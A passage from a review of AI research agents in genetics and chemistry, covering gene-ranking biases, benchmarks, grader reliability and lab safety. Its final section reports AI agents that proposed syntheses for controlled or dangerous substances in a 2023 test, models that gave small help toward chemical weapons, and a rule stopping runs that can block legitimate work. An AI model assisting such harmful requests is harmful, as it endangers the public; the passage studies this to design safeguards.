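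This bias can also distort a benchmark. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 on new cases published after 2023 to check whether it had memorised the old ones, and its top-10 accuracy rose to 44%. They found the new cases by searching for gene names, which probably brought in more patients with well-known genes.

The order in which genes are listed also affects their ranking. In *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave models a patient's symptoms and a shuffled list of 5, 25 or 50 genes, one of which was the true cause. The later a gene came in the list, the worse its average rank. An agent that gives its model genes in alphabetical order would therefore favour genes whose names come early in the alphabet.

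Their remedy is to split the list at random into groups of five, have the model estimate each gene's probability within its group, repeat this with new groups and average the results. This improved GPT-3.5's rankings, especially for long lists. They did not try it on GPT-4 because of the cost. Neeley and colleagues say the method reduces both biases. It should work well against the bias from list order, since each gene appears in many positions. It is less clear why it would reduce the bias from fame, since a famous gene is equally famous in every group, and higher accuracy alone doesn't show that this bias has gone.

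Invented gene names are the easiest of these problems to fix. When asked for 50 genes, GPT-3.5 once started with the real gene OPA1 and counted up to OPA50, making up symbols along the way. Ordinary code can check each name against the official register of human genes and reject those that aren't there. If the agent ranks only genes in which the patient has a rare variant, the same check also removes famous genes unrelated to the case.

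A laboratory can look for the other two biases by ranking the same genes again in reverse order, and then with another patient's symptoms. A gene that stays at the top whatever the symptoms are is probably there for a reason unrelated to them. Repeating the original run is also worthwhile. Of Kim and colleagues' experiments that found the right gene at least once in three identical attempts, 27.5% also missed it at least once.

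### Choosing genes for the next screen

In a perturbation screen, biologists switch genes off or on, usually with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and measure what happens to the cells. Genes that produce the desired effect when switched are called hits. A full screen covers about 19,000 genes, so a laboratory can save a lot of work by testing small, well-chosen batches.

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that chooses the batches. In each round, the program gives a language model a description of the experiment and the results so far. The model writes a reflection, a research plan and a list of genes to perturb next. If the model keeps suggesting invalid names or genes it has already tried, the program adds a summary of the remaining genes to the prompt. The agent can also search the literature, look up genes that share a biological pathway with earlier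 hits, and use a second model to criticise its choices.

The team tested the agent on data from six past screens instead of running new ones. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, or 32 per round for one smaller screen. The team compared it with Bayesian optimisation, which trained a small neural network on the results after each round. The score is the hit ratio, the percentage of a screen's hits that a method finds. Testing 640 of 19,000 genes at random should find about 3.4% of the hits.

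The table compares the agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools, with the best Bayesian method for each screen. The last two columns include only non-essential genes. Essential genes, which cells need to survive, are hits in almost any screen, so they are easy to guess and less informative.

| Effect measured | Random | Best Bayesian | Agent | Best Bayesian, non-essential | Agent, non-essential |
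|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interferon-gamma in T cells | 3.7 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Interleukin-2 in T cells | 3.1 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Growth of CAR-T cells | 3.3 | 6.9 | 13.0 | 5.9 | 13.3 |
| Choline recycling in pancreatic cells | 16.0 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| T cells' resistance to tumour signals | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Tau protein in neurons | 3.4 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

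Roohani and colleagues report an average improvement of 21% over the best Bayesian method. Most of that comes from one screen, on the growth of CAR-T cells, immune cells engineered to attack cancer. Across the other five screens, the average gain in the table is only about 4%. The result is stronger for non-essential genes, where the agent was ahead on all six screens, by 46% on average and by about 31% without the CAR-T screen. The comparison somewhat favours Bayesian optimisation, because a laboratory wouldn't know in advance which version would do best.

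The CAR-T data had not been published, so the model could not have memorised them. Its training data probably included similar work, since three of the other screens also used T cells. The agent did little better than chance on resistance to tumour signals, and its developers suspect that its performance depends on how much researchers have written about each type of cell. Its choices overlapped little between screens, so it does not simply pick the same famous genes every time.

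People did no better than random picking on five of the six screens. This surprisingly poor result suggests that the human baseline was not a serious test of what a specialist in each field could do.

Tools raised the hit ratio of a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, by 23.5% on average, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 10%. Even without tools, the larger model may have been able to produce much of the information they returned. This is a good reason to test an agent with and without each tool before paying to run them all.

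The team also tested pairs of genes, a much larger search space with 100,576 combinations. After five rounds of 32 pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found 40 hits, Claude 3 Haiku 45 and random picking 16. The test did not include a Bayesian method, so it shows only that both models beat random picking.

In a longer test on the interferon-gamma screen, with 30 rounds of 32 genes, the agent did better with its earlier results than without them. Gupta and colleagues found no such benefit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their test with shuffled results, but that test lasted only five rounds. The model may need many rounds before the results add much to what it learned in training.

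### How GeneAgent checks its own statements

After a screen produces its hits, biologists want to know what the genes have in common. GeneAgent, built partly by the makers of GeneGPT, takes a set of genes and names the biological process they share. It doesn't rank them, but its way of checking explanations is useful for ranking agents, which also have to write them.

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) has GPT-4 propose a name for the process and explain what each gene does. The agent then breaks its answer into claims, for example that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a kind of signalling. It sends the gene names to biological databases, compares the results with the claim, and marks the claim as supported, partly supported, refuted or unknown. It checks the name first and revises it if necessary, then checks the explanation and writes a final version. The databases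 provide evidence from outside the model, which matters because asking a model whether its own answer is right often produces a confident yes.

Across 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent checked 15,848 claims and found 84% supported, 1% partly supported and 8% refuted, with the rest unknown. The names it gave the gene sets were closer than plain GPT-4's to the ones experts had assigned, though not always by much. By similarity in meaning, 76.9% of GeneAgent's names were closer to the expert-assigned name than to at least 90% of other possible terms, compared with 74.5% of GPT-4's. The team blocked databases that would have revealed the expert-assigned names.

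Human reviewers examined 132 of GeneAgent's checks, drawn from ten gene sets, and judged 92% correct. They relied on the evidence in the agent's own report, so the figure mainly measures whether GeneAgent read the database entries properly. If a database lacks a gene's function, the agent may reject a true statement and the reviewer may agree with the rejection. Wang and colleagues found cases in which the agent rejected an accurate name for a gene set, and one in which it approved a poor one.

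This matters most for poorly studied genes, because databases contain the least about them. An agent that drops every claim it can't confirm will again favour well-known genes. It would be better for the final answer to separate "refuted" from "no evidence found", so that a biologist can tell wrong claims from new ones.

Two experts also compared GeneAgent with GPT-4 on seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells. They generally found GeneAgent's answers more relevant and complete, but they rejected both systems' answers for one set of 49 genes. GeneAgent had named that set "Cytosolic Ribosome", which left out the genes for ribosomes inside mitochondria, and its output covered only 13 of the 49 genes.

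### From a high rank to a cause

A ranked list of genes always has a top entry, even if the true cause isn't on it. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by using only solved cases, in which the cause is known and usually present in the data. In a new patient, however, the disease may not come from a single gene, the test may have missed the variant, or nobody may yet have linked the gene to any disease.

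OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard gave the model o3 Deep Research each patient's symptoms and a filtered table of variants. In 48 of 51 solved cases, the model found the right gene and variant in both of two runs. In 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve, it led to 18 diagnoses (4.8%).

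A suggestion counted as a diagnosis only after at least two people had reviewed the variant under the rules that clinical laboratories use to classify variants. The variant had to qualify as pathogenic (disease-causing) or likely pathogenic, and a certified laboratory had to confirm it. The clinical team then returned the result to the family. The laboratory test confirms that the patient has the variant, while the evidence that it causes the disease comes from other sources, such as symptoms, the pattern of inheritance and reports of other patients.

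Seven of the 18 were diagnoses that someone else had already made but that were missing from the records the team reviewed. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful or probably harmful. A program that rechecks old cases whenever those databases change might have found these without a language model. The study did not compare the two approaches or measure how much time experts spent on wrong suggestions.

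In one case, a child with early psychosis also had heart, immune and developmental problems, and a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22. The model suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. A program that ranks only the variants in its input table could not have proposed this deletion, because the table did not list it. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

A screen gives more direct evidence of cause than a patient's DNA does, because the biologist changes the gene and sees what happens. Repeating the experiment can rule out a chance result, but even then the finding applies only to the cells tested. A gene that changes how T cells behave in a dish may have no effect on a patient's disease. An agent's high ranking of a gene is only a prediction until someone perturbs that gene.

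The evidence is weakest when an agent links a gene to a disease for the first time. In one patient with vitiligo, which causes patches of skin to lose their colour, o3 Deep Research picked out a small deletion in the gene S1PR1 and proposed how it might reduce pigment and keep immune cells in the skin. OpenAI says this explanation needs to be tested experimentally. Everyone carries rare variants that do no harm, so one patient isn't enough to show that the deletion contributes to vitiligo. Biologists would need to find the same kind of variant in unrelated people with vitiligo and show in cells that the deletion has the proposed effects.

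## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

A single success at making a molecule or finding a disease gene doesn't show how often an agent will fail. To measure that, an evaluator has to choose the tasks, the graders and a baseline, and run the agent enough times. Each of these choices can change the result. ChemCrow, for example, beat plain GPT-4 when chemists graded the answers but lost when GPT-4 graded them.

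### Exam questions and research decisions

Exam questions are the easiest tasks to mark because they have known answers and a program can check thousands of them. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) presents ChemBench, a set of 2,788 chemistry questions, about 90% of them multiple-choice. The researchers also gave 236 of the questions to 19 chemists. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, got almost twice as many right as the best chemist.

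Most of these chemists were doctoral students, and the questions covered the whole of chemistry, which favours a model trained on text about all of it. The results by topic are more useful than the total. On questions from a German certification exam about restricted chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right and the chemists 3%, yet the models did poorly on chemical safety overall. On questions about how many signals a molecule would give in an NMR spectrum, o1-preview was right only 22% of the time. Answering them requires working out the molecule's symmetry, and the models were given only its SMILES string, while the chemists were given a drawing.

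The models' scores also didn't depend on how complex the molecules were. Mirza and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may rely on a molecule's resemblance to their training data instead of reasoning about its structure. People who pass a chemistry exam can usually do related things that the exam didn't cover, but it is much less safe to assume this of a model.

Exam questions also go out of date quickly, because they can't be used to compare models once most models score near the top. Experts score about 70% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% on it in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

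MedChemBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026 with the announcement *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, is closer to research. Its 99 problems come from 117 papers and patents. Most of them give the model the evidence that a drug team had at some point in a project and ask it to interpret the results or choose a compound. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, gives these scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which did best:

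| Part of the test | Share of available credit |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing molecular structures | 95.4% |
| Ranking and selecting compounds | 50.4% |
| Predicting numerical properties | 47.0% |
| Whole test, including scientific explanations | 84.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3% on the whole test, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.2%. Astra's overall score is so far above the scores for selection and prediction that most of the points must have come from structures and explanations. The 50.4% score is therefore more relevant to a laboratory that wants help deciding which compound to make next.

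A problem about drugs that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research, shows why selection is hard. One compound blocks the protein in cells at a lower concentration, but another gets into cells more easily and lasts longer when exposed to liver enzymes. The model has to predict such trade-offs before seeing the measurements. In a similar ChemBench task, models were asked which of two compounds they preferred for a drug project. Their choices were often no closer to those of a drug company's chemists than random guesses would be.

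MedChemBench tests only the model inside an agent, because each answer is a single attempt without tools or feedback. An agent could check a compound with a property-prediction program or in a laboratory, so the 47.0% figure may matter less in practice. OpenAI says the results do not establish whether models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions. It also considers the test nearly saturated, and has proposed a version in which agents can look things up, run calculations and revise their work.

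### Leaked answers

A model's training data may include the test questions, and an agent with web access may find the answers during the test, as it could with GeneTuring. OpenAI can't rule out that its models were trained on the papers MedChemBench is based on.

ChemBench's files contain a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that developers can search for to keep the test questions out of their training data. This works only if developers search for the string and the copies they collect still include it. It also can't remove the exams and textbooks that many of the questions came from.

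As with reaction optimisation, unpublished results are a better safeguard. Most laboratories have many in their notebooks, including failed reactions, which rarely appear in papers. A test made only of successful reactions can't show whether an agent would recognise one that would fail.

### How chemists and GPT-4 graded ChemCrow

Many research tasks have no answer key, so somebody has to judge the answers. Bran and colleagues worked with chemists to write 14 tasks for ChemCrow, including planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining how reactions happen. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 without tools, prompted to act as an expert chemist.

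Four chemists graded both answers to every task. They scored each answer on the correctness of its chemistry, the quality of its reasoning and how fully it completed the task, and they said which answer they preferred. Bran and colleagues also used a model grader, a language model that scores another model's output. Their grader was GPT-4 again, under the name EvaluatorGPT. They prompted it to act as a teacher marking students' work, judge whether each answer addressed the task and was soundly reasoned, and list strengths and weaknesses.

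The chemists preferred ChemCrow, mainly because its chemistry was more accurate and its answers more complete. EvaluatorGPT rated GPT-4 higher, usually because GPT-4's answers were fluent and looked complete, although the chemists found invented facts in them on closer reading.

The chemists did prefer GPT-4 on some easy targets, such as DEET and paracetamol, where it could give a fuller answer from memory. ChemCrow was at some disadvantage on these because it was instructed to use tools even when the model could answer without them. ChemCrow's advantage over GPT-4 grew on harder and less familiar tasks, where a chemist is more likely to want help.

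In the results section of the published paper, Bran and colleagues report that the two systems scored about the same for reasoning. In the conclusion, however, they list reasoning among ChemCrow's advantages, as they did in their preprint. Similar scores are more plausible, since GPT-4 did the reasoning in both systems.

The 56 human scores on each measure come from only 14 tasks, so they provide less information than scores from 56 different tasks would. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks may have introduced bias, and that others can't reproduce individual answers exactly because OpenAI controls GPT-4. The finding about EvaluatorGPT is more convincing, because a model without enough chemical knowledge to avoid a mistake probably can't detect the same mistake in another answer. Current models have far more chemical knowledge than GPT-4 did, so they would catch many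 of the errors it missed, but they will still miss errors that fall outside that knowledge.

### A grader that could read the source

Model graders can do much better when they have something to check the answer against. Rampal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated evaluation agent for Q&A pairs and reticular synthesis conditions*, built such a grader, QAutoEval, for reticular chemistry, the study of frameworks such as MOFs. They had earlier used a language model to write questions and answers about published papers. Some of these were wrong or unrelated to the paper, and QAutoEval looks for them.

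QAutoEval receives the full paper, its supporting information, the question and answer, and a fixed set of labels with instructions for applying them. Four language models each vote for a label, with o1's vote counting most. On 252 papers with about 20 questions each, the resulting labels matched human labels 97–98% of the time.

EvaluatorGPT had to judge from its own knowledge whether a synthesis was good, whereas QAutoEval only has to check whether an answer agrees with a document it is given. QAutoEval's success is therefore good evidence that models can check whether an agent has reported a paper correctly, but it doesn't show that they can judge a new synthesis, for which there is no such document.

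The 97–98% is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the question-and-answer pairs were sound. In an early comparison of voting rules, the best version was 96.2% accurate. It recognised 99.4% of the sound pairs but only 36.8% of the faulty ones. These figures imply that about 5% of the pairs were faulty, so a grader that approved every pair would have been about 95% accurate.

Rampal and colleagues noticed the problem and tried the grader on a paper with many faulty pairs, and it approved all of them. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly rewrite the instructions using examples of the grader's mistakes. The final version caught many more faults, though it was still better at recognising sound pairs than faulty ones. They had also tried training GPT-4o on their human labels, but most of the examples were sound, so the model mostly learned to approve.

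Negative examples are scarce in almost every area of chemistry because journals mostly publish what worked. Anyone who builds a grader should include known failures in its test and report what share of them it catches, along with how many good answers it rejects.

Human labels contain mistakes too. In one set of 523 questions, QAutoEval and the human labels disagreed on 45. The team rechecked these and judged QAutoEval right on 30, the original label right on 11 and neither right on 4. But the team had built the grader, and it didn't look for questions where the grader and the original label made the same mistake. An outside chemist should do this kind of recheck and include some questions where the grader and the label agreed.

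### Rubrics and who builds the test

Experts can make open-ended answers easier to grade by writing criteria in advance for what a good answer must contain. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 research tasks in biology and drug development, with an average of 25 criteria each. A criterion might require the answer to mention an important limitation of a laboratory test. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the credit.

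GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with attached files or web links, such as figures and long DNA sequences. Agents spend much of their time reading files like these, so the lower pass rate is probably a better guide to how well they would perform.

The company whose model scores highest on LifeSciBench also developed the benchmark, and the same is true of MedChemBench. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and when OpenAI had 453 outside reviewers assess LifeSciBench's tasks, over 96% of their ratings were favourable on every question about task quality. But a developer can unintentionally favour its own system by choosing tasks that suit it or by spending more time on its prompt than on a rival's. ChemCrow's developers also helped write the tasks on which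 it won.

*TxBench-PP* (2026) tests agents on early drug research and was developed outside the companies whose models it compares. It grades answers by fixed rules, so an answer can't score higher for being fluent. But this requires every answer to fit a set format, which excludes most explanations and plans.

### With and without tools

An agent's score means little without a comparison, such as the score of the same model without the tools. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), first released as *Tooling or Not Tooling?*, extended ChemCrow to 29 tools and tested the extended agent on two kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o as the model.

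| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a SMILES into a systematic name | 0 | 70 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12 | 78 |
| Suggest ingredients for a product | 0 | 42 |
| School and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 |

Tools greatly improved performance on specialised tasks but mostly lowered scores on exam questions. The pattern was similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except that tools raised its score on college calculations from 60.7% to 65.9%. The three exam sets are fairly small, at 70 to 223 questions, but ChemCrow also scored lower than the models without tools on all of them.

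A chemist reviewed the GPT-4o version's mistakes. On the specialised tasks, over 99% came from the tools, usually because a prediction program was wrong. On the school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors, such as applying a wrong fact halfway through or choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and reading their output distracts the model from the problem, and that wrong or conflicting output confuses it.

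When the task was to suggest ingredients, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded one, although chemists can often make a molecule in several ways. The 42% and 0% scores may therefore both leave out some workable answers.

Some of the tools also help newer models less. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, 2025) tested models without tools on 816 questions about molecules and reactions. Models that reason at length before answering got 50–57% right at their highest settings, while the others got 3–7%. The reasoning models could also turn SMILES into systematic names, which GPT-4o never did correctly in Yu and colleagues' sample. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison whenever they change the model, and remove any tool that no longer helps.

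Yu and colleagues' main result is easier to trust because it was unfavourable to their own system. Their test leaves out another useful comparison, a fixed script that calls the same tools in a set order. If the script does as well as the agent, the agent's performance is due to the tools.

### How errors compound

Research tasks usually take many steps, and a small error rate at each step can ruin a large share of the runs. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is:

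0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

To succeed in 95% of runs, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Checking each step makes a run much more likely to succeed. If a checker catches half the errors and the agent fixes them, the share of steps that end up right rises from 95% to 97.5%, and a ten-step run succeeds about 78% of the time. A second check that catches half of the remaining errors would raise this to 88%. But if the second checker is the same model, it may miss the same errors as the first, which would leave the success rate at 78%.

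Steps are independent if a mistake at one makes mistakes at the others neither more nor less likely. Often they aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands the request, for example, may get every step wrong. Suppose a task has ten steps, and all we know is that each is right 95% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, the other 95% succeed. If no run has more than one error, half of the runs fail. The success rate for the whole task could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

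The 95% may also be wrong. Developers often test a step separately with clean input, but in a real run the model also has to deal with a long log of earlier results. However, agents correct some mistakes during a run, and only errors that remain at the end should count. Coscientist, for example, corrected its heater-shaker code after an error message.

An evaluator should measure complete runs as well as single steps, because only complete runs show how often the agent finishes the job. Changing one component at a time, as AutoLabs's developers did, helps show where the errors come from.

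### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

Catching half the errors would be easier if the model could flag its doubtful answers. Mirza and colleagues asked several models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. If a model's ratings are well calibrated, the answers it rates higher are correct more often.

For some models, confidence had no meaningful relationship to correctness. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1 for the one question it got right and an average of 4 for the six it got wrong. Seven questions are very few, but high confidence in wrong answers is especially dangerous for someone deciding whether to handle a chemical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better calibrated on average, but on questions about hazard symbols its confidence was nearly the same for right answers (2.0) as for wrong ones (1.83).

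GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and newer models may be better calibrated. A laboratory can test this with little effort by asking its agent for a confidence rating on a few dozen questions with known answers. Until it does, it shouldn't let the agent skip a check just because the model is confident.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose agents A and B both succeed in 60% of their attempts. A has a 60% chance of solving any task on each try, while B always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. With five tries at each task, A will solve 99% of the tasks at least once but only 8% of them every time. For B, both figures are 60%.

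Which agent is better depends on the consequences of failure. Agent A is more useful for proposing catalysts if a robot can test five proposals cheaply and keep the best. Agent B is more useful for handling a scarce sample, if we know which tasks it can do.

Researchers write pass@k for the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries and pass^k for the chance of succeeding every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many papers give only the success rate on a single try, often measured by running the test once.

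Current models differ widely on these measures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), each model tried 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task all 20 times was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single tries and had a 46.9% chance of succeeding in all 20. If its chance of success were 58.3% on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about 0.002% of the time. It is therefore much more like agent B, in that it nearly always solves some tasks and usually fails others.

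A model's answers can be consistent but wrong, as one problem in MedChemBench shows. The model had to join a central structure and two side groups into a molecule containing a ring of 18 atoms. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra got it right all ten times, while GPT-5.6 Sol got it wrong all ten times, building a ring with only 15 atoms. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol again, or taking a majority vote of its answers, would not have helped. Repeated runs are therefore useful only if something else checks the answer.

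A few runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about an agent's success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a task with no successes so far may still have some chance of success. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time will succeed three times in a row about a third of the time, and could easily be mistaken for a reliable one. It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time.

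Repeating the same few tasks can't replace testing on a wider range of tasks. In *TxBench-PP*, each system tried 100 tasks three times. The best one, based on Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 178 of 300 tries, or 59.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.1% to 67.6%. With 300 independent tries, the interval would have been narrower, about 54% to 65%, but an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so repeated tries add less information. GPT-5.5 came second with 55.3%, which is too close to say with confidence which is better.

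*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends comparing the actions and resource use of repeated runs, as well as their outcomes. An agent that reaches the right answer through different actions each time is harder to audit, and in a laboratory one run may use much more of a reagent than another.

### Judging a claimed discovery

When a company announces that its agent has discovered something, the result may be true even if the agent is unreliable. An agent that proposes 100 catalysts may find a good one by luck. The steps below therefore test both the agent and the discovery, using the example of a claim that an agent has found a better catalyst.

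1. Choose the baseline before the experiments start. Give a specialist, a conventional optimiser and a random selection the same number of experiments as the agent. Run the agent's model without its tools too.
2. Repeat the whole search, starting from the original request. Three runs are a bare minimum, and more are better if they are cheap. Report all of them, including the ones that found nothing, and say where people stepped in.
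3. Ask experts from outside the team to judge the proposals without knowing where they came from. Mix the agent's proposals with those from the baseline and with some that are known to fail, put them all in the same format and remove the tool logs. At least two experts should judge each one, so that it is clear how often they disagree.
4. Confirm the result at the bench. A chemist should run the new catalyst and the old one side by side, at a larger scale than the robot used, and identify the product with a method that could prove the claim wrong. Chemists repeated 14 of the Chan–Lam reactions by hand before OpenAI announced that result. For a new material, identifying the product may be the hardest part, as the A-Lab dispute showed.
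5. Have another laboratory repeat the work with its own reagents and equipment, using only the written procedure. It should have no stake in the result, and it should publish what it finds even if the catalyst turns out to be no better than the old one.

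## Checking for accidents and misuse

An agent that reliably makes the right molecule can still put people in danger. An honest user may cause an accident by unknowingly following an unsafe procedure, or someone may misuse the agent to get a correct procedure for making something harmful. A laboratory needs different checks for accidents and misuse because warnings help honest users, but someone who intends harm will ignore them.

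### ChemCrow's safety rule

Laboratories normally admit only trained chemists, who can often tell when a procedure looks wrong. ChemCrow also gives procedures to people without this training, and Bran and colleagues warn that following its advice could cause accidents. They therefore required it always to check a substance's safety data before going any further. When a user asked how to make paracetamol safely, ChemCrow first confirmed that paracetamol was not a known controlled chemical, then gave an answer that included general laboratory precautions.

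It is sensible for a model to check safety data before it writes a procedure, because it writes from the text it already has and the data can then change the procedure. If it checks afterwards, it may just add a warning to a bad plan.

Checking only the target molecule isn't enough, though. DEET is neither controlled nor explosive, but the reaction ChemCrow used to make it releases hydrogen chloride, which is corrosive. Combinations of ingredients can also cause problems. In the Chan–Lam project, chemists removed a solvent from the plan because it might have reacted with some of the oxidants. OpenAI doesn't say whether they feared an accident or a spoiled comparison, but a check for controlled or explosive substances could have passed every ingredient. Safety data sheets usually list the materials a chemical must not touch, so ordinary code could check every pair of ingredients, and ten ingredients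 make only 45 pairs.

A reaction that is harmless in a 30-microlitre well may overheat in a flask. Scaling up from 30 microlitres to 300 millilitres produces 10,000 times as much heat, but the surface it escapes through grows only about 460-fold if the vessel keeps its shape. An agent should repeat its safety check whenever someone scales up a procedure, even if the chemistry hasn't changed.

### How well models recognise hazards

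A model can miss a danger even when a lookup returns the right data. LabSafety Bench tests whether models recognise laboratory hazards, using 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. In 3,128 open-ended questions about the scenarios, a model has to identify hazards and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. None of the 19 models in the original evaluation scored above 70% on identifying hazards. Commercial models did better than open ones on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage on the scenarios.

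All of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score higher. But the gap between the two kinds of question also appears in *LABSHIELD* (2026), which tested 33 models that can interpret images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Scores on general multiple-choice safety questions poorly predicted how safely a model would behave when controlling a laboratory robot. Models that reason before answering assessed risks more accurately and consistently. Performance also depended heavily on whether the model noticed the unsafe object or condition, which a written question usually describes.

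Accidents can also develop during an experiment whose plan looked safe. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use photographs, instrument screens and experimental records to judge what is happening and what to do next. Experts wrote the 756 questions and a marking scheme for each. The eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, with Claude Opus 4.7 highest.

The marking was strict, so these scores look worse than they are. On a subset of 100 questions, five people with or working towards a PhD averaged 45.9%, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. With so few people, the gap between Claude and the PhD group means little. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers and were also among the models tested. But when two experts rescored about a fifth of Claude's answers, their averages differed from the automatic ones by less than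 1.5 percentage points in every category.

The models did worst on the work that follows a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, where the right action depends on what the chemist has already done. Li and colleagues found that common mistakes among the three leading models were misreading the evidence and choosing an explanation or action that conflicted with it. A better camera might reduce misreading, but it won't prevent a model from proposing the wrong response to a problem it has correctly identified. *LabOPBench* covers laboratory decisions in general, so its scores don't measure accident rates. They do suggest that a hazardous reaction needs a safeguard besides the agent, ideally one that doesn't rely on interpreting images, such as a temperature sensor that cuts the heating at a fixed limit.

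### Controlled chemicals and the 2023 test

ChemCrow uses the same lookup to guard against misuse. If the requested molecule is on its list of controlled chemicals, ChemCrow stops the run and displays a warning that proposing compounds with similar properties would be illegal and unethical. Stopping the run is stricter than a safety warning, which leaves the decision to the user. It can also block legitimate work, because some controlled chemicals are medicines that licensed researchers study.

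Coscientist relied more on the model's judgement. In April 2023, Boiko and colleagues gave it 11 requests for controlled or dangerous substances but carried out none of the syntheses. For four of them, the agent proposed a synthesis and then searched for instructions for running it. It refused the other seven, five of them only after a web search had returned more information about the substance.

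Eleven requests are too few to give a useful failure rate. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share of answered requests could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. The test also didn't establish whether the four answers would have worked, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The five late refusals are more informative because they show that the agent started researching a request before anything stopped it. A check in ordinary code could run before the model begins to plan. But screening by known names works poorly for unfamiliar substances, and Boiko and colleagues recommend adding software that predicts from a molecule's structure whether it might be harmful.

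### Layers of protection

The model can refuse a request, a cloud laboratory can screen the experiments it receives, people can keep control of the equipment, and developers can withhold an agent's code. These barriers cover different situations. Coscientist, for example, could either send code to a robot or write a procedure for a person to follow, and a cloud laboratory's screening would miss the written procedure.

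| Layer | Covers work done by hand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Yes | Varies between models and over time |
| Screening by a cloud laboratory | No | Has to recognise harm from the instructions alone |
| Human control of equipment | No | Reviewers need enough time and knowledge |
| Withheld code | Partly | Other people can build a similar agent |

Better models don't always refuse more harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. In ordinary single questions, it was also slightly less likely than Claude Opus 5 to give a harmless response, mainly when the request concerned illegal substances. Earlier in the year, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic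 warns* (2026) reported that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons when operating a computer. Anthropic considered the overall risk low but not negligible.

It is also hard to know how well a refusal test applies to expert chemistry. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoSBench*, point out that many earlier safety tests used either requests that need almost no scientific knowledge or fairly low-risk questions. They built a test covering six scientific fields to fill this gap. A model can also respond differently to the same prompts on different days, according to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*. SecureBio now repeats its test of 542 biology prompts regularly. In the first month most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless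 prompts to about 57%. A laboratory that depends on a model's refusals should therefore rerun its own test regularly, even if it hasn't changed anything.

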